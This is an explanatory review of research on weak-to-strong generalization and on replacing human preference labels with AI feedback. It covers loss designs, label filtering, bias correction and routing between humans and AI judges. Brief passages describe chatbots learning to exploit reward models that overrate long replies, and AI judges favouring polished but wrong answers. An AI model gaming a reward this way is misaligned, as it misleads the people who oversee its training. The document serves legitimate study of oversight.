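### The auxiliary confidence loss

Training on weak labels pushes the student towards all of its supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. To weaken that push, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which rewards the student for agreeing with itself:

loss = (1 − w) × CE(prediction, weak label) + w × CE(prediction, hardened prediction).

CE is cross-entropy, and the hardened prediction is the student's own answer turned into a flat yes or no. The sum is the same as a single cross-entropy loss with this target:

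target = (1 − w) × weak label + w × hardened prediction.

This is hard bootstrapping with a schedule and a different way of hardening. The weight w (α in the paper) rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The students are pretrained, which makes such a short warm-up less risky than it would be for a fresh network.

The hardening threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch becomes "yes". Suppose a batch has four questions and the student gives "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. The first two become "yes" and the other two become "no", even though the third had a 0.70 probability of "yes". This stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for every question. It also causes errors, because a random batch of 32 seldom contains exactly 16 questions whose answer is "yes", so even a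 perfect student would get about two hardened answers wrong per batch. Balancing made little difference for most pairs of models but a large difference for a few. It requires known class frequencies and is practical only when there are few classes.

The weak labels are probabilities, so the student starts to override them at a lower w than it would override labels that put all their weight on one answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student's hardened answer is "yes". The target for "yes" is 0.2 + 0.8w, which passes 0.5 when w reaches 0.375. For the largest students, that happens after only 10% of training. By the end of the warm-up, the target favors the student's answer in practically every disagreement. An answer just above the threshold then counts as much as a near-certain one, despite the name of the loss.

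The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student recovered almost the whole gap on many datasets. The loss did a little worse than ordinary training when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. It did not help on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with gold labels.

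In chess, the team instead trained a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that supplied its labels, which recovered more of the gap than a single large step. The chain helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. For reward models, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the raters' preferences, added 10 to 20 points of PGR.

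### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student can overfit to its supervisor before it has seen any example twice. In reward modelling, when the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy on gold labels rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. Because no example had been repeated, the student was presumably learning the general pattern of its supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels.

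Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires gold labels. Using held-out weak labels instead left PGR on the language tasks 10 points below the best, because a weak supervisor's errors, unlike random noise, follow the same patterns on held-out examples as on the training set. With the confidence loss, stopping at the best moment would have added only about 5 points, which suggests that the loss prevents much of the overfitting to weak labels.

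After ordinary training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions the supervisors got wrong.

### Using the student's answer only where it is likely to be right

The confidence loss gives the student's answer the same weight on every question. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) instead trained a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a given question correctly. They tested the student on questions with gold labels from ARC, a set of school science questions, and trained the classifier on which ones the student got right.

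On a new dataset, the target is the student's answer (w = 1) when the classifier's probability is above 0.8. Otherwise, the target is the weak label moved one-tenth of the way towards the average label of the other questions in the batch, with more similar questions given more weight.

The table shows PGR in per cent for Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter student, under two supervisors. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA questions about everyday situations.

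| Supervisor and method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: weak labels only | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2: confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2: reverse KL | 48.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-2: selective | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B: weak labels only | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B: confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B: reverse KL | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
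| Qwen-1.8B: selective | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss produced a student with 62.2% accuracy, below the supervisor's 64.9%. The same loss helped on SciQ, where GPT-2 was no more accurate, so the supervisor's accuracy doesn't explain the result. The student was weaker on BoolQ. Trained on weak labels alone, it reached 65.9% there, compared with 77.9% on SciQ, so its own BoolQ answers were hardly better than the labels they were replacing. The confidence loss includes no check on whether the student's answers or the labels are more reliable.

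The selective method did best in all six comparisons, but it used gold labels from ARC, which the other methods in the table did not use. Lang and colleagues also trained the classifier alongside the student without using it to choose labels. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, this alone gave a PGR of 64.4% on SciQ, 33.1% on BoolQ and 29.7% on CosmosQA. Most of the gain on SciQ and BoolQ could therefore come from the extra training data. Smoothing the weak labels, which needs no gold labels, did almost as well on those two datasets but made no difference on CosmosQA, so the CosmosQA results are the strongest evidence for choosing labels by question.

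PGR also magnifies small differences in accuracy when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. On SciQ with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, the selective method leads the confidence loss by 11 points in PGR but only 1.1 points in accuracy.

The classifier works less well on questions unlike its training data. Lang and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a question the student can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, where guessing gives 0.5. After training on ARC, the classifier scored 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It scored only 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a developer who used it to choose overrides in mathematics would do no better than chance.

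### Reversing the loss

Reverse KL leaves the labels alone and changes how the loss compares them with the prediction. Training with cross-entropy on fixed labels amounts to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ label(k) × log [label(k) / prediction(k)]. Yao and colleagues proposed swapping the two:

reverse KL = Σ prediction(k) × log [prediction(k) / label(k)].

Reverse KL weights its terms by the student's own probabilities, which protects the student's confident disagreements with the weak label. If the weak label gives "yes" 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9, cross-entropy pushes the score for "yes" down by 0.70 and reverse KL by 0.32. If the student gives it 0.99, cross-entropy pushes the score down by 0.79 and reverse KL by 0.06. The effect resembles a trust weight that rises with the student's confidence, though nobody sets it explicitly.

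Reverse KL gives only partial protection. It slows the copying of confident disagreements, but the student still has an incentive to copy because both losses are lowest when it reproduces the weak label exactly. Reverse KL also needs soft labels, because a label that gives some answer a probability of zero can make the loss infinite. In the tests by Lang and colleagues, reverse KL beat ordinary training in all six cases. It beat the confidence loss on BoolQ and CosmosQA but not on SciQ.

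### Filtering the teacher's labels

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) estimates which weak labels are right and trains the student only on those. It drops the other labels rather than overriding them with the student's predictions, which get no weight.

A trust function is a small neural network that reads the teacher's internal activations at the last token of its answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The developer trains it on a source dataset with gold labels, then applies it to the teacher's answers on an unlabelled target dataset, ranks those answers by that probability and keeps the highest-ranked. For the multiple-choice tests, the source was MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and the targets were five other benchmarks.

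The table compares student models trained on equal numbers of examples. AIME is a mathematics competition. The mathematics models used reinforcement learning, and the others used ordinary supervised training.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
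| Multiple choice, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

In the multiple-choice tests, filtered weak labels did at least as well as gold labels in six of eight teacher-student combinations. In chess, they did much worse than gold labels for the larger OLMo2 students.

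Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student rather than from the teacher, so their percentages are not PGR. For the OLMo2-13B student in the first row, unfiltered weak labels recovered 12% of the gain that gold labels gave. Measured from the teacher's 43.1%, the same result is a PGR of 83%, because the student was far ahead of its teacher before training began. PGR can therefore be high even when the weak labels taught the student very little.

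Weak labels can beat gold labels here because the filter also changes which examples the student sees. In chess it favours easier puzzles, while the comparison with gold labels used random ones. The Qwen3-14B student scored 44.1% with the teacher's moves on the filtered puzzles and 39.9% with gold labels on random puzzles. When the team replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions on the filtered puzzles, only 4.7% of the labels changed and the student scored 43.6%, so nearly all of the advantage came from the selection of puzzles. The remaining 0.5 points may reflect official solutions that were not the best moves, since a chess engine often preferred the teacher's move where the two differed.

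Burns and colleagues also tried filtering, by keeping the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. For the OLMo2-13B student on multiple choice, selecting by confidence gave 75.1%, barely better than no filter and well below the trust function's 80.9%, so the activations seem to carry information that the teacher's stated confidence doesn't.

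Filtering also improved results in a chain of models. The team started with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher and trained a series of larger chess students, each of which labelled puzzles for the next. The final Qwen3-14B model scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher and 39.1% when the chain had no filter.

The method's main drawback is that it needs labelled source data. In chess, AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The source must also resemble the target. A trust function trained on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied to others had an average AUC of 0.92, but one trained on chess and applied to multiple choice scored 0.56.

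In the multiple-choice tests, the team used gold labels from the target dataset to decide how many examples to keep, though not which ones. For a developer without those labels, they suggest checking a small target sample and keeping every label above the lowest trust score at which this upper bound stays below a chosen error rate:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Here n is the number of checked labels above the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039, so a 10% limit allows an observed error rate of up to about 6%. In the reported test, a 10% limit kept 16% of the labels, and the actual error rate stayed below the limit. The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance, and choosing the threshold by searching through many makes the bound somewhat too optimistic.

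### When disagreement measures the gain

A developer needs no gold labels to measure how often a student disagrees with its supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that under certain conditions this disagreement also measures how much the student has improved.

Their main result is about predicting numbers, such as how soluble a molecule is:

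student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement.

If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.5 and the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions is 0.2, the student's average squared error is at most 0.3.

The proof treats every possible prediction rule as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The rules the student can learn form a region that contains the truth but may not contain the supervisor's rule. Training on weak labels moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to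 truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth.

The student improves because it can't reproduce some of its supervisor's mistakes. If the set of rules the student can learn includes the supervisor's rule, the student copies that rule exactly, so it never disagrees with the supervisor and gains nothing.

The conditions are demanding because the student must be able to represent the truth, its possible rules must form a convex set, and training must find the closest one. Training only the last layer of a network on a squared error satisfies the convexity condition, but training the whole network generally doesn't. When the student can only approximate the truth, or learns from a limited sample, the bound gains extra error terms.

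Those terms matter in practice. In one test on molecules, Charikar and colleagues trained a student with eight different supervisors. In every case, the student's actual error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement, for instance 1.07 against 0.90. This estimate was still useful for ranking supervisors, since the one with the lowest value also produced the best student. But calculating it requires the supervisor's true error, and therefore some gold labels.

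*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted combination of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. Disagreement in these results is a distance between probabilities, which may not rise or fall with the number of answers that differ.

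For accuracy on yes-or-no questions, simple counting gives

gain in accuracy = disagreement rate × (2r − 1),

where r is the share of disagreements in which the student is right. If the models disagree on 20% of questions and r is 0.75, the student is 10 points more accurate than its supervisor. If r is 0.4, it is 4 points less accurate. The confidence-trained student that fell below GPT-2 on BoolQ must have been wrong in more than half of its disagreements. Estimating r takes gold labels, but only on a sample of the questions where the models differ.

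Charikar and colleagues showed the same danger by swapping the two models. With the better model as the supervisor, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The roles can also reverse by accident, as they did when the team pretrained both networks on very little data. The smaller network learned better internal features, so the larger one became the weak model in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover disagreement caused by a confidence loss, because it assumes a student trained only to match its supervisor.

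### Training without external labels

If the student's own judgment is good enough, it may not need a supervisor's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models entirely on labels that the models had produced themselves, so that w is 1 from the start. Their method looks for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It scores a set by

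score = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Two different final answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right, so marking both "correct" counts as a contradiction. So does preferring reply A to reply B and also B to A.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

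1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, change the labels involved to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.

The search can return to examples it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

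A Llama model trained on these labels reached 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to GSM8K problems, compared with 78.1% with gold labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% with gold labels. In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on crowdworkers' labels. The test labels for this task were the majority votes of four people, while each crowdworker training label came from one person, so the model predicted the majority better than a model trained on individual raters' labels did.

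Wen and colleagues then used the method to train an assistant. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it for reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding, possibly because human labels are more accurate on tasks with definite answers. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus judged the assistants, so the comparison depends on how good that model's judgment is.

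*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces the missing supervision to the pretrained model, which it treats as a prior, a starting view of which patterns of behaviour are plausible. The most coherent set of answers is the one that is most probable under that prior. Choosing this set uses no labels, but the whole process still depends on what the model learned from its pretraining data.

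The method therefore works only for concepts that the model already has. Wen and colleagues invented a rater who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model's labels were no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the general idea of a good poem. The same would happen with any unusual preference or local rule, even if the model were far more capable than the people who hold it. Unlike a disagreement about arithmetic, where either the model or the label is wrong, a disagreement about what somebody wants may only mean that the person wants something unusual.

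Choosing labels for coherence can also produce useless answers. Giving every example the same label makes each one easy to predict, and this almost always happened in the comparison of replies without the check for contradictions. In Wen and colleagues' plan, people still write the principles that the labels should express and check that the model interprets them as intended.

### Are human errors easier to copy?

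These results apply to human oversight only if people and small models make similar kinds of mistake, and Burns and colleagues warn that they may not. Language models learn from human writing, so a very capable one should be good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. But ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a large model to predict a small model's mistakes. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. If human mistakes are easier to imitate, the published PGR figures are too optimistic.

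To test the extreme case, the team added the weak label to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then imitate its supervisor by repeating the label. Average PGR fell from about 20% on the original questions to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on a few tasks, but not nearly enough to offset the drop.

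A second experiment used linear classifiers on a fixed set of features. The supervisor saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When the team replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

Human errors probably lie between these extremes, though the human mistakes in CIFAR-10 were easier for networks to memorise than comparable artificial ones.

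Burns and colleagues also warn that much of what their students needed was already in the pretraining text in some form, such as answers to science questions on internet forums. Abilities beyond the human level wouldn't appear there, so they may be harder to bring out. In one mildly reassuring test, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a model that had seen only unlabelled images in pretraining. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate on ImageNet and the student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so PGR was about 42%.

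The most direct test would use real people who know less than the model, and Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. Wen and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with adults, who had to say which of two blog posts was more likely to have been written by a man. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a model trained on its own coherent labels reached about 80%, the same as with gold labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' answers failed to bring out its full ability. But this doesn't show that the model imitated human mistakes, because only 54% of the 48 training answers were right, and labels so close to chance contain little information about the task.

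## Replacing human preference labels with AI feedback

Chatbots learn much of their behaviour from people's judgments about which of two replies is better. These judgments are expensive to collect, so since 2022 developers have increasingly used a model to compare the replies instead. This model is usually separate from the one being trained, but developers still have to decide how much of the training signal should come from people and how much from a model.

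### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records which of two replies to the same prompt a rater prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example in which somebody asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the rater prefers this answer. Most people find it easier to choose between replies than to write an ideal one.

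Developers use these labels to train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have changed so that it outputs a single score. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

A lead of one point means people should prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels by minimising cross-entropy loss. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shorter method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

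Errors in preference labels can do more damage than errors in ordinary labels, because reinforcement learning in effect searches for replies that the reward model overrates, including kinds that no rater ever saw. For example, if raters tend to prefer long replies, the reward model learns to score them higher, and the chatbot then learns to write them.

With AI feedback, a model rather than a human compares two replies to a prompt and picks the better one. The rest of the training can stay the same.

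### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

The earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, describes two stages:

1. A model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrites it. The principle might ask whether the answer encourages violence. After several rounds with different principles, developers fine-tune the model on the final versions.
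2. A feedback model reads two replies, labelled (A) and (B), together with one or more of the principles. Its choice between "A" and "B" becomes the preference label. These labels train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

People wrote the list of principles, called the "constitution", and continued to compare replies for helpfulness. The AI labels covered harmlessness, so the reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences. That makes it hard to tell how good the AI labels were on their own.

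Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one set of chatbots on human preferences and another on the preferences of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model with no special training for the task. The second method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). To label a pair of replies, they prompted the model to reason about both, then they took the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the preferred reply. Models often favour whichever reply comes first, so the team repeated the question with the order reversed and averaged the results. Each label was a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

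Human evaluators then judged the trained chatbots. The baseline in the table is the same chatbot before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. In a third test, evaluators judged 64% of the baseline model's replies to risky prompts harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human feedback and 88% for the one trained with AI feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

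The judge did not need to be more capable than the chatbot. With a judge of the same size as the chatbot, evaluators preferred the trained version's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. The team also dropped the reward model and had the judge score each new reply from 1 to 10 during training, which raised that figure to 74%. With the same method, evaluators preferred the trained version's helpful dialogue 66% of the time. In the dialogue experiment, the judge was the same model that training started from, so the whole training signal came from the model's own judgment, which corresponds to a trust weight of 1.

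Most people can easily tell a good reply from a bad one on these tasks, and so can a language model. The team also tried combining human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work better.

### Where AI labels fail

An AI judge's accuracy can vary widely with the kind of prompt. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, used ChatGPT to label replies to Chinese and English prompts, then had people check 500 pairs in each main category. ChatGPT's preference was right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, the last of which is no better than chance. ChatGPT tended to favour the more detailed and better-presented reply, even when the answer was wrong.

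The chatbot trained on these labels learned the same priorities. People preferred its replies to the earlier version's more often than before, but the share of replies they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to better style and the fall to less accurate answers.

The researchers changed the labelling method for the two weak categories, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. These have standard answers, so ChatGPT only had to extract each reply's final answer and compare it with the standard one. Any correct reply then ranked above any wrong one. Between two correct replies, ChatGPT judged the reasoning, and pairs of wrong replies had no effect on training. Label accuracy rose to 80% in mathematics and 82% in multiple choice. The cost of labelling a prompt with nine replies rose only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan, whereas three human annotators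 cost 6.3 yuan for a single pair.

With these labels and extra training on harmful prompts, the satisfaction rate rose by 2.08 points. The test had only 240 prompts, so the fall of 4.58 points amounts to eleven replies and the rise to five. The label accuracies are firmer evidence. ChatGPT was right on 59% of pairs overall, but this average is misleading because it doesn't reflect how accurate ChatGPT was on either open or multiple-choice questions. A developer therefore has to test an AI judge separately on each kind of prompt before relying on it.

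### What people still supply

By 2026 AI feedback had become a default method, and the price difference had grown. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI label costs less than one cent. Even so, AI labels have not completely replaced human ones. Companies rarely publish their full training recipes, but according to Lambert many in the industry regard human preference data as a major technical advantage. In the book, he advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows.

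Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and has revised the constitution for its Claude models. It has also experimented with letting groups of outsiders write principles. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, and has trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to written safety policies. NVIDIA has combined human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI with feedback from models.

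Much AI feedback now uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. If someone asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric might require exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and add that the descriptions should be clear. A judge model checks the reply against each criterion, and the results become the reward. This extends reinforcement learning to prompts with no single correct answer. When a program can check the answer, as in much mathematics and coding, developers often need no preference labels.

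People have thus moved from comparing ordinary pairs of replies to writing the principles and standard answers, labeling hard cases, and checking samples of the AI judge's work. Even in theory, a model can't replace their judgment about what people want, because its answer is only a prediction of theirs. For example, a model could only predict the preferences of the hypothetical rater who liked any poem that mentioned the sun.

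As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as having high noise and low bias, and AI labels as having low noise and high bias. Noise here means scattered errors. Bias means systematic errors, such as favoring long replies or the judge's own style, and collecting more labels from the same judge would not reduce it.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels barely reduces the bias. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer reply in 70% of 20,000 pairs, while people prefer it in 58% of another 1,000. In the combined set, the longer reply is preferred in 69.4% of pairs.

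The estimate is better if the AI judge also labels the 1,000 human-labelled pairs, because comparing the two sets of labels shows its bias. If the judge picks the longer reply in 71% of those pairs, it exceeds the human rate by 13 points. Subtracting those 13 points from the judge's 70% rate on the large set gives an estimated human rate of 57% there.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied this subtraction to the training loss:

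corrected loss = AI-label loss on the large set − (AI-label loss on the human set − human-label loss on the human set).

Each term is an average. When the judge and the person agree about a pair in the human set, the two losses for that pair cancel. When they disagree, the pair's contribution to the corrected loss is the negative of the model's score lead for the reply the person chose. Training therefore pushes that lead up at a constant rate, however large it already is. The two sets of replies may come from different chatbots, so the method gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble those in the large set.

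Xia and colleagues tested the method with a fifth of the labels from the trusted source. They deliberately biased the AI judges towards the first reply, the longer summary, or text the judge itself was likely to write. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a reference text.

| Task | AI judge's agreement with trusted labels | Simple mixing | Corrected loss | Trusted labels only, full set |
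|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

On the film reviews, the correction closed 55% of the gap between simple mixing and a full set of trusted labels. It closed 29% on summaries and 35% on dialogue. When a second model that was not used in training judged the results, the gains on summaries and dialogue were smaller, at 2.2 and 1.6 points. On summaries, the corrected loss with 10% trusted labels did about as well as simple mixing with 30%.

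The "trusted" labels in these tests came from other models, not people. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the summaries and dialogue and also judged the results in the table. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover one model's preferences from another's distorted judgments. Human raters disagree more, which would make the bias harder to measure.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and also warns that simply mixing biased AI labels with scarce human ones can misdirect training.

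When human labels are very scarce, the correction is itself unreliable, because a few unusual raters can change the measured bias a good deal. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore correct only part of the bias. The best weight for the human labels is approximately

a = B² / (B² + S/n).

The weight a given to the human labels depends on B, S and n. B is the average difference between the directions in which AI and human labels push the model, S is the random variation in the human labels' push that can't be predicted from the AI labels, and n is the number of human-labelled examples in each batch. If B² is 1 and S is 100, a should be 0.33 with 50 human labels per batch and 0.83 with 500. If B² is 4, a should be 0.67 even with 50 labels. The method corrects the whole bias when a is 1 and relies entirely on the AI labels when a is 0, so 1 − a works like a trust weight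 on the AI labels. The method sets a trust schedule by adjusting a throughout training according to the measured bias rather than elapsed training time.

In one experiment, reward models learned from human preferences for 5% of the pairs and from a smaller model's preferences for the rest. One of these AI judges agreed with people 74% of the time. The reward model's accuracy was 66% with the human labels alone, 68% with simply mixing the two sets of labels, 71% with a method that corrects the whole bias, and 78% with the adjustable weight.

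Part of that advantage probably has another cause. The team tested a judge with random settings, which agreed with people half the time, so its labels carried no information about their preferences. The adjustable weight still gave 71% accuracy, five points more than the human labels alone. Those five points must come from a side effect on training or from variation between runs. In most of the other experiments, the team simulated the AI judge by flipping correct labels at random, which is the easiest kind of error to overcome.

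All these corrections assume that the human labels are right on average. If the raters and the judge share a bias, the measured difference between them is zero and the bias stays in the training data.

### Learning to defer

The corrections use human labels on a broad sample of pairs. A developer can also reserve human raters for the pairs the AI judge is likely to get wrong. Lambert reports that later studies of AI feedback, which tested chatbots on a wider range of tasks, got the best results by sending difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model.

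The general theory is called learning to defer. For each example, the system compares the chance that the model is right with the chance that a human would be, and passes the example to the human if

chance that the human is right − cost of asking > chance that the model is right.

A human should decide when their chance of being right, minus a penalty for asking them, is higher than the model's. If the human would be right 75% of the time, the model 60%, and the penalty is 5 percentage points, the human should decide. If the human would be right only 62% of the time, the model should decide. Developers can learn this rule from examples that have a model's answer, a human's answer and a gold label. A simpler version, selective prediction, ignores differences in human accuracy and defers to the human whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold.

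In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler version at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a chatbot's sentence was factually accurate. They took 1,918 sentences from replies Google's Gemini had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The gold label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

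The AI rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts. The majority verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of usable attempts with that verdict became its confidence. If 30 of 40 usable attempts ended in "accurate", the confidence was 0.75. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

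The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters, 475 people recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, still below the AI.) The team kept the AI's rating wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, more often than either source alone. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

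People led by 10.8 points on the 280 sentences, which are 14.6% of the total, so the overall gain is 1.6 points. The team chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But every threshold in a fairly wide range below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

Routing worked partly because low confidence identified the AI's mistakes. If the team had sent 280 randomly chosen sentences to people, overall accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%, because people were less accurate than the AI on the set as a whole.

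The second is that people and the AI did not find the same sentences equally hard. Based on the published figures, the AI's accuracy fell from about 92% on the sentences it kept to 60.5% on the ones it passed to people. Human accuracy fell by only about 11 points, from 82% to 71%. If people had also been right on only 60% of the difficult sentences, asking them would have gained nothing.

Confidence-based routing misses the AI judge's high-confidence mistakes. A judge that always prefers longer replies will give its choice high confidence, so the rule never sends those pairs to a human. Checking a random sample would expose this bias, and the sample could also supply the labels for a correction like that of Xia and colleagues. Labels from low-confidence cases alone can't do this because they contain no information about the judge's high-confidence choices, so a developer needs some random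 checks even when routing works well.

### Helping the raters without misleading them

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences it had found difficult. The AI had already done a lot of useful work on these sentences, but its verdicts were wrong on about two-fifths of them. They divided raters into ten groups. One worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters for three of the groups. The last figure is calculated from the others in its row.

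| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI and made mistakes they would have avoided alone.

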